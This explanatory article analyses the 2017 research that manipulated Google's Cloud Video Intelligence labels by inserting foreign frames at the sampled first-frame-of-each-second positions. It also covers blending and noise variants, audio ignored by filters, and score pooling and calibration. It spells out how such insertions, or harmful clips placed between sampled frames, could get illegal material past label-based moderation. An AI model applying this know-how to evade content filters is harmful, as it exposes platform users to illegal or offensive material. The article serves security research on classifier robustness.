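# Changing the labels of cloud video-annotation services by inserting frames, and how such insertions can be detected

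## How video-labelling services read a video

Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, inserted a picture of a car into a wildlife video once every two seconds and sent the file to Google's video-labelling service. The service returned "Audi" as its highest-confidence label, at 98 per cent.

Developers use the service, Cloud Video Intelligence, through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software submit a video and receive a description of it. The description consists mainly of labels, which are words or phrases for things in the footage. Google Cloud's *Analyze videos for labels* gives the example of a train at a crossing, for which the service returns "train", "transportation" and "railroad crossing", each with the time it appears. The labels for the original wildlife video included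 "Animal", "Wildlife" and "Zoo", but after the insertion they all related to the car.

These labels make footage searchable as text. A media company can use them to sort an archive, a search engine can match a video on its content as well as its title, and a security firm can look for one event in many hours of recordings. Platforms such as YouTube and Facebook also need to check uploads for illegal material. *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) quotes a YouTube figure that users were uploading more than 400 hours of video every minute in 2015. People cannot watch that much, and analysing every frame with software would be very expensive.

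### Frames, frame rate and compression

A video file holds a series of still pictures, called frames, and usually a sound track. The frame rate is the number of frames per second (fps). Cinema film runs at 24 fps, some video standards at 25, and some high-definition cameras record at 30, 50 or 60. At 25 fps, each frame stays on the screen for 40 milliseconds.

A foreign frame is a frame whose picture does not belong to the video, such as the car among the animals. The insertion rate is the share of a video's frames that are foreign. At 25 fps, one foreign frame every two seconds is a rate of 2 per cent (1 in 50), and one every second is 4 per cent (1 in 25).

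Raw video takes up too much space to store or send, so an encoder compresses it and a decoder rebuilds the pictures for playback. The usual methods are lossy, meaning that the rebuilt picture resembles the original but doesn't match it exactly. An encoder saves space within each frame, and also between frames by storing only what has changed since the previous one. For example, the lawn behind a running dog takes up little space after the first frame. Compressing an inserted frame this way saves hardly any space, because almost everything in it is new. An ordinary picture of a car is still recognisable after compression, but faint changes to individual pixels are much less likely to survive.

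### The processing chain

Hosseini and colleagues could not see Google's code, so they based their model of the service on published research on video classification. A year earlier, Google researchers had described a similar series of steps in more detail in *YouTube-8M* (Abu-El-Haija, Kothari and colleagues, 2016). They assembled about 8 million YouTube videos with labels from a list of 4,800 topics and tested several ways of predicting those labels. Their models were research baselines that illustrate the steps, though the commercial service may differ at any of them.

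A video-labelling system first decodes the compressed file into frames. It then picks the few frames it will analyse, a step called frame sampling. A one-minute clip at 25 fps has 1,500 frames. A system that reads one frame per second analyses 60 of them, or 4 per cent, and the other 1,440 do not affect the labels. Sampling loses little information from ordinary footage, since a frame usually looks much like the one 40 milliseconds before it, and it greatly reduces computation. The YouTube-8M collection contained more than 500,000 hours of video, which its makers estimated would take over 50 years to process at playback speed. They therefore decoded one frame per second and stopped after the first six minutes of each video.

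Sampling can be fixed, using the same positions every time (the first frame of every second, say), or random, using new positions on each run. Under fixed sampling, the insertion rate is a poor guide to what the system analyses, so the measure that matters is the sampled share, the percentage of analysed frames that are foreign. If 60 foreign frames are inserted in the one-minute clip, one in each second, they make up 4 per cent of the video, but the sampled share is 100 per cent if each sits at a sampled position and zero if each sits one frame later. Hosseini and colleagues inferred from their 2017 tests that Google's service read the first frame of every second. Google Cloud's current documentation gives a sampling rate of one frame per second for labels on individual frames, but no rate for labels on shots or whole videos.

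Each sampled frame then goes through an image classifier as if it were a photograph, so movement plays no part at this stage. Abu-El-Haija and colleagues used Inception, a network trained on a large collection of photographs to recognise objects, to turn each frame into a list of 2,048 numbers. They compressed the list to 1,024 numbers and, in the simplest of their methods, trained a separate classifier on these lists for each of the 4,800 topics. Each classifier gives the probability that its topic applies to a frame.

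To get from frames to the whole video, this method takes an average. If the video has *F* sampled frames, and *p(e | x_j)* is the probability that topic *e* applies to frame *j*, then the video's score for *e* is

$$p_v(e) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F} p(e \mid x_j)$$

The researchers chose the average over the maximum so that a stray detection in one frame would barely affect the score and the score would reflect how prominent a topic is. Suppose that one of 60 sampled frames shows a car and scores 0.98 for "car", while the other 59 score zero. The maximum is 0.98 and the average is about 0.016. Averaging protects the score only while inserted frames are rare in the sample. If all 60 sampled frames show the car, the average is also 0.98, whatever the remaining 1,440 frames contain.

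Averaging the frames' scores was a weak method, and its top-ranked label was right for 50.8 per cent of the test videos. A standard classifier reached 60.5 per cent when given the average of the frames' number lists, and a network that took the frames in order reached 64.5 per cent. All three methods start from the same frames, sampled once per second, so a better way of combining them still leaves out the frames in between.

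This step produces a set of video labels, each of which describes the video as a whole. Each label has a confidence score between 0 and 1, such as the 98 per cent for "Audi", which is the service's estimate of how likely the label is to be right. Labels for single shots and single frames have scores too, as sample code in a Google Cloud how-to guide shows. The service then drops labels with low scores. Google's default cut-off is 0.3 for video and shot labels and 0.4 for frame labels. If "Animal" is missing from the list of video labels, the classifier may therefore have given it a score of 0.25 rather than found no animal at all.

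The service also divides the video into shots, which are unbroken runs of frames from one camera, bounded by cuts or gradual transitions. Software commonly measures how far each frame differs from the one before, for instance in how many pixels it has at each level of brightness, and marks a new shot wherever the difference passes a threshold. This takes many more frames than labelling does, because finding a cut means comparing neighbouring frames. Google Cloud's *Shot change detection* describes a default in which the service examines every complete picture in the video, which suits shot detection better than labelling at one frame per second. A foreign frame differs sharply from the frames on both sides of it, so it tends to create false shot boundaries in addition to any effect on the labels.

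Once the software has found a shot, it can label the shot as if it were a short video. Changing all of these shot labels is harder than changing the video labels, because each shot has its own. To change them all, Hosseini and colleagues inserted one foreign frame every second, whereas one every two seconds had been enough for the video labels.

### Black-box access and targeted manipulation

The Washington researchers had the same black-box access as any customer, meaning they could submit inputs and read outputs without knowing how the system worked inside. They aimed for targeted manipulation, in which the person who alters the video decides in advance what the labels should be. This is harder than just making the labels wrong.

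They put the aim in mathematical form. Let *X* be the sequence of frames in the original video, *F* now the whole labelling system, and *y\** the output that the manipulator wants. The task is to find an altered video *X\** such that

$$F(X^*) = y^* \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert X - X^* \rVert \le \epsilon$$

The second condition limits the amount of change to *ε*, which the researchers set at the point where a person could still perceive the original video's content. They described a change that the person would not notice as preferable, but did not require it. Foreign frames differ from most other alterations in how they stay within the limit. Each affected frame changes completely, for example from a lion to a car, and the total change stays small only because so few frames are affected.

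### An ordinary picture in the wrong place

Research on attacks of this general kind is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the field as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of learning systems. One of its examples is an altered image that makes a classifier mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

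In the classic adversarial example, the attacker computes small changes to a picture's pixels that make the classifier mislabel it, although a person still sees the original object. When a foreign frame shows a car, the classifier correctly answers "car". The error occurs afterwards, when the system treats the frames it sampled as representative of the whole video.

Hosseini and colleagues preferred inserting a foreign frame to making small computed changes, because lossy compression is likely to filter out such changes before the classifier receives the picture, and computing them is difficult with only black-box access. When they submitted videos made up of adversarial examples, the service was robust to them. An ordinary picture survives compression, and the attacker can use one without knowing anything about the classifier. However, the attacker has to work out which frames the system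 samples, by submitting test videos and comparing the labels, and insert the picture there. A more accurate image classifier would not prevent the attack, which relies on the classifier labelling each frame correctly.

### Label replacement, omission and suppression

In label replacement, every returned label describes the foreign frames and none describes the original video, as happened with the wildlife video. In omission, the system misses some content because too few sampled frames, or none, contain it. Sampling makes both possible, but foreign frames must occupy sampled positions to replace the labels, whereas content must fall between those positions to be omitted.

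The gaps between sampled frames can be long. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied video language models, which use sampled frames to answer written questions in text. Many of these models read a set number of frames, such as 8, 16 or 32, however long the video is. With 16 evenly spaced frames in a two-minute video, the gap is eight seconds, so a four-second clip can fall entirely between two frames. In an hour-long video, the gap would be four minutes.

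Cao and colleagues also describe losses that occur after sampling. A model may compress each frame so heavily that a small patch in one corner disappears, or it may generate text that follows the usual patterns of language more closely than the picture. Suppression occurs when later processing loses content that is present in the sampled frames. This may also have happened with the wildlife video. If the service was reading one frame per second, the car could fill at most half of the sampled frames, yet the service returned no labels for the animals in the others.

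If someone inserted pictures of a news event into unrelated footage, a search engine that relied on the labels would offer that footage to users looking for the event. Label replacement would also leave the owner of a video catalogue with entries that describe the wrong content and no simple way to find them. A video of illegal material could get past moderators if it had a harmless picture at the sampled positions, because a filter that works from labels would let it through.

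Omission matters most to people who use software to avoid watching everything. A surveillance reviewer who searches the labels for an event will not find it if it fell between two samples. This can happen even in footage that nobody has tampered with, since sampling at one frame per second can miss anything that lasts less than a second. Moderators can likewise miss a harmful clip that falls between samples in a mostly harmless video. People who skim a video while reading a generated summary may assume the video is safe because the summary mentions nothing harmful.

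A manipulator who wants to replace a video's labels would like viewers to overlook the inserted frames. In their study of omission, Cao and colleagues instead required the inserted clips to last more than a second and remain plainly visible, so that viewers would see what the model failed to report.

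## Black-box tests of Google's service in 2017

*Announcing Google Cloud Video Intelligence API, and more Cloud Machine Learning updates* (Li, 2017) introduced the service on 8 March 2017, at Google's Cloud Next conference. Two days later, *Video Search* (Price, 2017) quoted a Google blog post describing it as "now in Private Beta", a trial open to selected users. Google had also put up a demonstration page where anyone could submit a video from Google's cloud storage and read the results. Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran ran their first tests within weeks, most probably in March, since the results were public by 3 April. In April, they and Andrew Clark of Worcester Polytechnic Institute used the demonstration page to work out which frames the service was reading.

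### Twelve altered videos

The researchers took three sample videos that Google supplied on the page, "Animals", "GoogleFiber" and "JaneGoodall". They first submitted the videos unaltered and checked that the labels fitted. For "Animals" the service returned seven labels, including "Animal", "Wildlife", "Zoo", "Terrestrial animal" and "Tourist destination". They then chose four unrelated pictures (a car, a building, a plate of food and a laptop) and made twelve altered files by inserting each picture into each video once every two seconds.

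In April they tested the same twelve combinations with one picture every second. The table combines these results with those Hosseini and colleagues published from March and gives only the label with the highest confidence score in each case.

| Video | Inserted picture | One every two seconds (March) | One every second (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Car | Audi, 98% | Audi, 98% |
| Animals | Building | Building, 89% | Building, 97% |
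| Animals | Plate of food | Pasta, 99% | Pasta, 99% |
| Animals | Laptop | Laptop, 91% | Laptop, 98% |
| GoogleFiber | Car | Audi, 98% | Audi, 98% |
| GoogleFiber | Building | Classical architecture, 95% | Classical architecture, 95% |
| GoogleFiber | Plate of food | Noodle, 99% | Noodle, 99% |
| GoogleFiber | Laptop | Laptop, 91% | Laptop, 98% |
| JaneGoodall | Car | Audi, 98% | Audi, 98% |
| JaneGoodall | Building | Classical architecture, 95% | Classical architecture, 95% |
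| JaneGoodall | Plate of food | Pasta, 99% | Pasta, 99% |
| JaneGoodall | Laptop | Laptop, 91% | Laptop, 98% |

The top labels are the same in both months, and so are eight of the twelve scores. The lower entries matter too, because a label such as "Animal" there would mean that the service had kept part of the original content. The researchers published screenshots of the full lists from March and reported that every label related to the inserted picture, which makes all twelve cases label replacement. With the laptop in "JaneGoodall", for example, the service returned "Laptop" at 91 per cent, "Personal computer" at 83, "Consumer electronics" at 51, and "Computer monitor" and "Computer hardware" at 41 each.

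To test the shot labels, the researchers inserted each of the four pictures into "Animals" once every second. Every shot label then described the inserted picture. Their screenshots show only one shot for each picture, but they state that they checked the others. The insertions also completely changed where the service placed shot boundaries.

In the March paper, the researchers said their main result depended on inserting the picture once every two seconds "and in appropriate places", but they did not explain which places were appropriate. Quartz's *Artificial intelligence used by Google to scan videos could easily be tricked* pointed out that the team had shown that the attack worked but had not found out why.

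### How the researchers found the sampled frames

In the April tests, Hosseini and colleagues first submitted the same video several times. The labels, confidence scores and shot boundaries were identical each time, so the service appeared to be deterministic and not to choose frames at random. But a system that picked its frames at random once, and reused that choice whenever it received the same file, would give the same results. The next test used a different file for each query, which also addressed this possibility.

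The researchers made a one-minute video in which every frame was the same picture of a building. The service returned ten labels, among them "Building", "Facade" and "Courthouse". They then replaced the first frame of every second with a picture of a car. At 25 fps, the frame rate they normally used, this changes 60 of the 1,500 frames. For the altered video, the service returned fourteen labels, all about the car, from "Audi" and "Vehicle" down to "Bumper" and "Audi RS 4".

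Next the researchers restored the first frame of every second and put the car in the second frame instead. The service again returned the ten building labels. They then tested each later frame in turn, up to the last frame of every second, and the labels always concerned only the building. At 25 fps the whole series takes 26 videos, counting the unaltered one. The researchers repeated the series with other videos that differed in content, length, frame rate, picture quality and compression format, and reported the same pattern in all of them.

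The simplest explanation for this result is that the service based its labels only on the first frame of each second. When the car was in the first position, the other 24 frames of every second all showed the building, yet they produced no labels. A system that used all the frames, even unevenly, would be unlikely to produce no labels from 96 per cent of the video. The car had no effect on the labels in any later position, but that alone might only mean that one frame in 25 is too few to register.

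The published lists have the same ten labels for the unaltered video and the video with the car in second position, but the last three labels are in a different order. If the service read only the first frame of each second, and those frames were identical in the two videos, the order should not have changed. Compression may be the reason, because a car in the second frame can affect how the encoder stores the frames around it, so the decoded building pictures may differ very slightly. The researchers did not publish the scores for these lists, which makes this explanation hard to confirm.

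The evidence also counts against compression as an explanation for the main result. An encoder stores some frames as complete pictures and the rest as changes from their neighbours. If the service read only the complete pictures, and one happened to fall at the start of each second, the car would have an effect at that position even if the service did not choose frames by their timing. But encoders commonly store a complete picture wherever the scene changes abruptly, so they would often store the car as one at any position, and it had an effect only at the first. The same pattern also held across different compression formats.

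The shot labels followed the same rule. The service detected one shot in the unaltered building video and 60 in each altered version, one per second, because the sudden appearance of the car made it start a new shot. It gave all 60 shots car labels when the car was in the first frame of every second, and building labels when the car was at any other position. For example, a shot that begins at the tenth frame of one second and ends just before the tenth frame of the next contains exactly one sampled frame. That frame showed the building, so the shot received building labels even though it opened with the car.

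This also means that the service did not discard the other frames. It must have compared them with their neighbours to find the 60 boundaries, so it had detected an abrupt change at each car, but that information did not affect the labels. The researchers wrote that the labelling "can be reduced to" a function of the first frame of every second, which describes how the service behaved and leaves open how Google had built it. Google Cloud's current documentation gives the same rate for frame labels but does not specify which frame the service uses in each second.

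The rule explains the "appropriate places" in the March paper. With one picture every two seconds, they are the first frames of every other second. Pictures inserted anywhere else would not affect the labels, even at regular intervals. Someone who picked one of the 25 positions at random and kept to it would have a 1 in 25 chance of success. In practice the chance may be much better, because a person who puts the first picture at the start of the video and then counts in whole seconds will hit the sampled frames without knowing about them. The March paper does not state whether the researchers found the places this way or by trial and error.

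The researchers also replaced two frames per second at random positions, twice as many as in their main attack. The labels stayed mostly the same as for the original video, and none related to the inserted picture. The technology site Motherboard had described the method as inserting pictures "at regular intervals", which is accurate but incomplete, because the intervals must also match those at which the service samples frames.

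### Inserting a frame and replacing one

Both papers call the method image insertion. In the building test, though, the researchers replaced existing frames, and in the April paper they call the main attack both insertion and replacement. The two operations affect the file differently.

Replacing frames doesn't change the video's length. In a one-minute video at 25 fps, the editor replaces 60 of the 1,500 original frames with foreign ones. Insertion keeps all the original frames and pushes the later ones back. To have a foreign frame at the start of every second, the editor must add one before every 24 original frames, which lengthens the video to about 62.5 seconds. Unless the editor also stretches the sound track, the sound will be about two and a half seconds ahead of the picture by the end.

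A small counting error can defeat the attack. Suppose the editor adds a foreign frame before every 25 original frames, treating those 25 as one second of video, and leaves the frame rate at 25 fps. The foreign frames are then 26 frames apart, while the service reads every 25th frame. The service therefore reads a foreign frame at the start and then only once every 26 seconds. In the one-minute example, it would read 63 frames, of which three, or about 5 per cent, would be foreign. Randomly replacing two frames per second gave an average share of 8 per cent and had no visible effect, so this version would probably fail too.

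The researchers give an insertion rate of 4 per cent for one picture per second, which fits either inserting or replacing frames if it refers to the finished video. The choice makes no difference to the labels as long as the foreign frames occupy the sampled positions. It could matter to a viewer, who misses a fraction of a second of the action if frames are replaced, or sees it pause for the same time if they are inserted. It also matters to anyone who has a copy of the original, since only insertion changes the number of frames.

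The inserted frames can come from a second video instead of repeating a single picture. The researchers point out that someone could replace the first frame of every second with the frame from the same moment of that video. The service would then return the same video labels for both videos, although 24 of every 25 frames were different.

### Lower rates, blending and noise

Hosseini and colleagues also looked for ways to make the alteration less visible, such as inserting fewer frames. When they inserted the picture once every two seconds, the service still returned only labels for the picture, as it had in March. At lower rates, it returned labels for both the picture and the original content for some of the videos. The researchers do not report which lower rates they tried or how many videos gave mixed results.

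If the service reads one frame per second, a picture inserted every second fills all of the sampled frames, one inserted every two seconds fills half, and one inserted every four seconds fills a quarter. Labels for the original content therefore began to reappear when the inserted picture filled less than half of the sampled frames, at a share that varied between videos. The sampling rate alone cannot explain why those labels were still missing at exactly half, which depends on how the service combined its frames.

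Another variation was to blend the foreign picture into the original frame. If *x_V* is the video frame and *x_A* the foreign picture, the new frame is

$$x'_V = \alpha x_V + (1-\alpha)x_A$$

The researchers set *α* to 0.75, which gives the original frame three quarters of the weight and the picture of the car one quarter. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the original and 40 in the car picture becomes 160. The result looks like the original scene with a faint car over it, but the service returned only labels for the car.

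A blended frame contains both pictures, unlike an ordinary foreign frame, and a person would describe it mainly as the original scene. The service sampled frames containing that scene but returned no label for it, so the blending suppressed the label. A better image classifier might well help here, unlike with ordinary insertion. The researchers did not report how many videos they blended, what scores the service gave, or whether weights below one quarter also worked, which makes the result less informative.

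In the last of these variations, the researchers tried only to make the labels wrong, not to choose them. They added impulse noise, also known as salt-and-pepper noise, to the first frame of every second. With this noise, each colour value in the frame has a set probability of changing to either 0 or 255, the ends of its scale. Each frame measured 300 by 500 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 450,000 values, so the 5 per cent density they used changed about 22,500 of them. They report that the service then returned entirely irrelevant labels, but they list none of them. Of the kinds of noise they tried, impulse noise needed the smallest change to mislead the service.

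They describe the noise as hardly noticeable, and one of their own measures allows a rough check. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB), compares an altered picture with the original and falls as the difference grows. The researchers cite 20 dB as the usual minimum for an acceptable noisy picture. Impulse noise does least damage to a picture that is mid-grey throughout, where every altered value moves by 127.5. At 5 per cent density, the average squared error is then 0.05 × 127.5², or about 813, which gives

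$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{813} \approx 19\ \text{dB}$$

Any other picture should score even lower, so the noisy frames fall a little short of the threshold for pictures that a person can look at for as long as they like. The researchers allowed for this by accepting heavier noise when it affects only one frame per second, but their claim therefore depends on how briefly each frame appears.

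The weakness probably came from how Google's software handled single pictures. On 25 April the University of Washington's *UW Security Researchers Show that Google's AI Tool for Image Analysis Cannot Cope with Noise* (2017) announced that the same group had defeated Cloud Vision, Google's labelling service for photographs, by adding noise to the photographs. If the video service treated each sampled frame as a photograph, noise in those frames would probably have a similar effect.

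The evidence that the service resisted classic adversarial examples is thin. The researchers report it in a one-sentence footnote, without stating how they computed the examples, how large the changes were or how many videos they tried. They had no access to Google's classifier, so they presumably computed the changes on another model and hoped they would also work on Google's. The failure may therefore reflect a mismatch between the two models, or the effect of compression, as much as any strength in the service. The noise result also suggests caution, because the noise changed individual pixels and survived compression well enough to spoil the labels.

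The sound track did not affect the service's labels. When the researchers submitted videos with the same pictures but different sound, the outputs were identical. They point out that someone could therefore add illegal or offensive speech to harmless footage and get it past a filter that relied on the labels. This would not require inserting frames or knowing the sampling rule. Sound left out of step with the pictures by inserted frames would not have affected the labels either.

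### How far the tests reach

The position test is the strongest part of the work. The researchers varied one thing at a time, covered every position within the second, and saw the labels switch completely at one position and at no other. With a deterministic system, such a result is convincing without many repetitions. It also gives a reason to expect the attack to work on untested videos, because a video's original content hardly matters if the service does not read it.

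The evidence for how often the attack succeeds is weaker. Only three of the real videos are named, and all three came from Google's own demonstration page. The researchers state that they also used videos they had recorded, generated or downloaded, and that the attack was "consistently successful", but they do not report how many videos they used or how many attempts, if any, failed. The twelve successes in the table come from three videos and four pictures. Even twelve successes in twelve independent, randomly drawn cases would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a failure rate as high as 22 per cent.

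The choice of pictures also favoured the attack. An image classifier easily recognises a car, a building, a plate of food or a laptop, and none of these could belong to a wildlife film. The published results do not cover cluttered pictures or pictures close to the subject of the video, such as a cow among zoo animals. Google's sample videos were a sensible starting point, however, because the service labelled the originals accurately, so the change in labels was clearly due to the insertion.

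In neither study did the researchers ask people to watch the altered videos and report whether they noticed anything. In the March paper, they call the change "hardly noticeable" because only one frame in 50 is foreign. In the April paper, they add an argument from published research on the speed of human vision. The low insertion rate is weak support for the claim, since a single frame of an Audi in a wildlife scene is on screen for 40 milliseconds no matter how often it recurs.

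All the results concern one service over a few weeks in the spring of 2017, while it was still in a trial stage. Google opened it to every cloud customer later that year, as Ramanathan announced in *Cloud Machine Learning Perception services updates*. SiliconANGLE's *Google launches new machine learning services for analyzing video and text content* (2017) reported its general release on 5 December. The Washington group's results predate both steps, and Google could have changed the sampling at any point without altering what customers saw on an ordinary video.

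### The university's statement and the press

On 3 April, the University of Washington published its account of the March tests, *Google's AI tool for video searches can be easily deceived* (Langston, 2017). The article quoted Poovendran as saying that machine learning systems usually perform best in harmless settings but are "susceptible to intelligent subversion or attacks" in real use. Hosseini said that the weakness "seriously undermines" the usefulness of the service in practice. Like the researchers, Langston wrote that the alteration was "hardly visible" because it affected only one frame in 50. The five-page paper by Hosseini and colleagues later appeared in the 2017 workshop proceedings of CVPR, a computer vision conference.

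A page of the University of Washington's electrical engineering department lists about 30 outlets that covered the story, from The Telegraph and The Verge to small technology sites. Reports differed on how noticeable the inserted images were to viewers. Quartz called the inserted car "only slightly noticeable", while Motherboard wrote of a "subliminal" image of a pasta bowl. These descriptions are not equivalent, since some viewers would notice a slightly noticeable picture, and the researchers had not tested either one.

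Many readers probably connected the findings with YouTube. Large advertisers were then withdrawing from the platform because their advertisements had appeared beside extremist videos, and Google had promised to use more machine learning to find such material. The researchers had also suggested that automatic labelling could help YouTube block illegal videos. Quartz first reported that YouTube used the algorithms behind the Video Intelligence API, then issued a correction saying that YouTube used separate algorithms and that nobody knew whether the attack would work on them. Marketing Dive, a trade publication, also reported that the test was limited and that Google was not using the API on YouTube or in any other product.

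The correction affects the claim that inserting a harmless picture could get an illegal video past a filter. The researchers replaced the labels but did not submit any video to a working moderation system. A platform may also re-encode an upload at a different frame rate before analysing it, which could move or remove single frames. The papers report no test on a file re-encoded in this way.

Other reports were less cautious. BGR's *Google's fancy new AI video tool can be completely fooled* (2017) said that the team had proved its point "beyond a shadow of a doubt" after examining how the API worked. When it appeared on 4 April, the team had published only the March results, which did not include the sampling rule.

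Google did not reply to Quartz or Motherboard before they published, and it does not seem to have responded publicly to the findings afterwards. The April study confirmed the March results, but it came from the same laboratory and used the same pictures and sample videos, so it was not an independent replication.

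## What the confidence scores show

The picture that produced the 98 per cent score for "Audi" did show a car, so whether the score was wrong depends on what it measures. Google Cloud defines the score for a video or shot label as "Confidence that the label is accurate". ActiveState's *Package videointelligence*, a copy of the interface definition from the service's beta period, has the same wording, so the definition probably applied to the 2017 scores too.

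The definition does not specify what makes a label accurate. "Audi" is accurate if a label only has to name something that appears in the video, since the altered file contains many pictures of an Audi, but it is wrong if the label has to describe what the video is about. On the first reading, the service's error is omitting labels such as "Animal" and "Wildlife". It gives no scores for labels it omits, so the user sees a high score beside "Audi" and nothing to indicate that the animal labels are missing.

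By default, the service drops frame labels that score below 0.4 and video and shot labels that score below 0.3. According to Google Cloud, customers can choose any cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9, but the company recommends the defaults, which it updates with each new model. The cut-off in 2017 may have been different, but it was no higher than about 0.41, because the laptop labels for "JaneGoodall" scored as low as 41 per cent. A strict cut-off would have done little to stop the attack. At 0.9, the highest value now allowed, the service would still have returned the top label in 11 of the 12 March cases.

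### Filling half or all of the sampled frames

If the service read the first frame of every second in both months, the inserted picture filled half the sampled frames in March and all of them in April. The last column below gives the score that simple averaging would produce when the picture fills half the sampled frames, assuming the original frames score zero for the inserted object.

| Inserted picture and top label | March, half of sampled frames | April, all sampled frames | Half, if the service averaged |
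|---|---|---|---|
| Car, all three videos ("Audi") | 98% | 98% | 49% |
| Food, all three videos ("Pasta" or "Noodle") | 99% | 99% | 49.5% |
| Laptop, all three videos ("Laptop") | 91% | 98% | 49% |
| Building, "Animals" ("Building") | 89% | 97% | 48.5% |
| Building, other two videos ("Classical architecture") | 95% | 95% | 47.5% |

With twice as many inserted pictures, four of the twelve scores were seven or eight points higher and the other eight were unchanged. The extra pictures may not have caused the increases, because the tests were weeks apart and Google could have changed the service in between. Hosseini and colleagues repeated the lower-rate test in April but did not publish its scores.

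In April, the top label for "Animals" was "Building", at 97 per cent, while no label scored above 95 per cent for the other two videos. If every sampled frame showed the same building, all three should have received the same labels and scores. Small differences in compression may explain the difference. Scores can apparently differ by at least two points even when the inserted picture is the same. The laptop's increase is harder to explain this way, because its score rose from 91 per cent in March to 98 per cent in April for all three videos.

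### How the service might combine its frames

Any account of how the service turned its frames into a video score is an inference from the outputs. Suppose it samples 60 frames, of which 30 show the car and score 0.98 for "Audi", and 30 show animals and score 0.95 for "Animal". Each label scores zero on the other frames. The average for "Audi" is then

$$\frac{30 \times 0.98 + 30 \times 0}{60} = 0.49$$

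which is half the score that the service reported. Taking the maximum gives the right score, 0.98, but it also gives "Animal" 0.95, and the service returned no such label.

Combining frame scores in this way is called pooling. Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, studied it in software that recognises sounds, where a system scores short stretches of a recording and then has to label the whole. Two of their rules fall between the average and the maximum by giving more weight to higher scores. If *y_i* is the score of frame *i*, they are

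$$y_{\text{linear}} = \frac{\sum_i y_i^2}{\sum_i y_i} \qquad y_{\text{exponential}} = \frac{\sum_i y_i e^{y_i}}{\sum_i e^{y_i}}$$

The April test inserted a picture at random positions twice per second. On average, about five of 60 sampled frames would show the picture, but the service returned no labels for it.

| Rule | "Audi", car in 30 of 60 | "Animal", car in 30 of 60 | "Audi", car in 5 of 60 |
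|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Exponential weighting | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Linear weighting | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maximum | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| What the service returned | 0.98 | No label | No label |

None of the four rules fits, because each applies the same formula to every label. Two subjects that each fill half of the frames, with similar scores, would come out nearly equal, so the service must have favoured the car in some way.

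The service may have learned to give some frames more weight than others. Wang and colleagues' fifth rule, attention pooling, is a weighted average in which a neural network sets the weights. If a car frame had 100 times the weight of an animal frame, "Audi" would score 0.97 and "Animal" about 0.01, close to the March result. But with those weights, five car frames out of 60 would give "Audi" a score of 0.88, which does not fit the result of the random test.

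The service may instead have merged the frames' lists of numbers and run the classifier once on the result, as one of the YouTube-8M methods did. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) proposed learned weights for merging such lists. Suppose a laptop frame has four times the weight of an original frame. The laptop then makes up 80 per cent of the merged list when it fills half of the sampled frames, and 27 per cent when it fills five of 60. Let *u* be this share, and let the classifier turn it into a score with an S-shaped curve:

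$$p(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4.0 - 7.9u}}$$

"Laptop" then scores 0.98 when the laptop fills every sampled frame, 0.91 when it fills half and 0.13 when it fills five of 60. The first two match the published scores, and the third is too low for the service to return. The animals would make up only a fifth of the merged list in the March test, so their labels could drop out too. But the values for the weight and the curve were picked to fit the results, so the match shows only that such a rule is possible. The rule also does not explain why "Audi" scored 98 per cent in both months, unless scores stop rising at about that level.

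A simpler explanation is that the service may have required a label to appear in, say, a quarter of the sampled frames, and averaged its score over only the frames where it appeared. The inserted picture was the same every time, so it would get the same labels in each frame, whereas "Zoo" might fit only some of the original frames. If the inserted picture made up half of the sampled frames, "Audi" would keep its 0.98, but a label found in 40 per cent of the original frames would drop to about 20 per cent of the sample and disappear. In the random test, the inserted picture's labels would disappear instead. This rule doesn't explain the laptop's increase, though.

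The published scores are not enough to show which explanation is right. To narrow down the explanations, someone would need to vary the number of inserted frames in one video and record every label and score on the same day.

### Calibration

A set of scores is well calibrated if the scores match how often the labels are right. Of 1,000 labels with a score of 0.98, for example, about 980 should be right. A common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort *n* predictions into groups *B_b* with similar scores, find the gap between each group's accuracy and its average score, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

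$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

A well-calibrated service can still be wrong about every altered video, because calibration is an average over many labels. Suppose an archive has 10,000 labels with a score of 0.98, and 200 of them are wrong. Twelve more wrong labels from altered videos would raise the error rate only from 2 to 2.12 per cent.

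Calibration can also change when inputs differ from the training data, known as dataset shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on shifted data, such as mammograms from different scanners. Classifiers adapted from foundation models (large models already trained on broad collections of data) were better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Methods that improved calibration on shifted data often made it worse on ordinary data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that older image models became overconfident on shifted pictures, while current models tended to be underconfident and stayed better calibrated.

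These studies concern pictures unlike the ones a classifier was trained on. An inserted picture of a car can be ordinary, so better calibration on single pictures would still leave "Audi" at 98 per cent.

Research on missing frames is more relevant because it tests whether a model becomes less confident when it sees less of a video. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Ortiz asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. When the model received six frames instead of up to 18, its average stated confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, and the median stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not reliably reflect a lack of evidence. However, its error rate rose only from 23.6 to 27.4 per cent, so good calibration would not have required a large fall in confidence.

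Another of Ortiz's tests supports the conclusion better. The model received frames from only one half of each video, and Ortiz measured the probability it gave to its chosen answer. Accuracy fell from 82.4 per cent to 77.3 per cent with the first half and 78.7 per cent with the second. The average probability hardly changed, going from 0.871 to 0.861 and 0.872 respectively. The test inserted no foreign frames, but it shows that a model can lose relevant evidence without becoming noticeably less confident.

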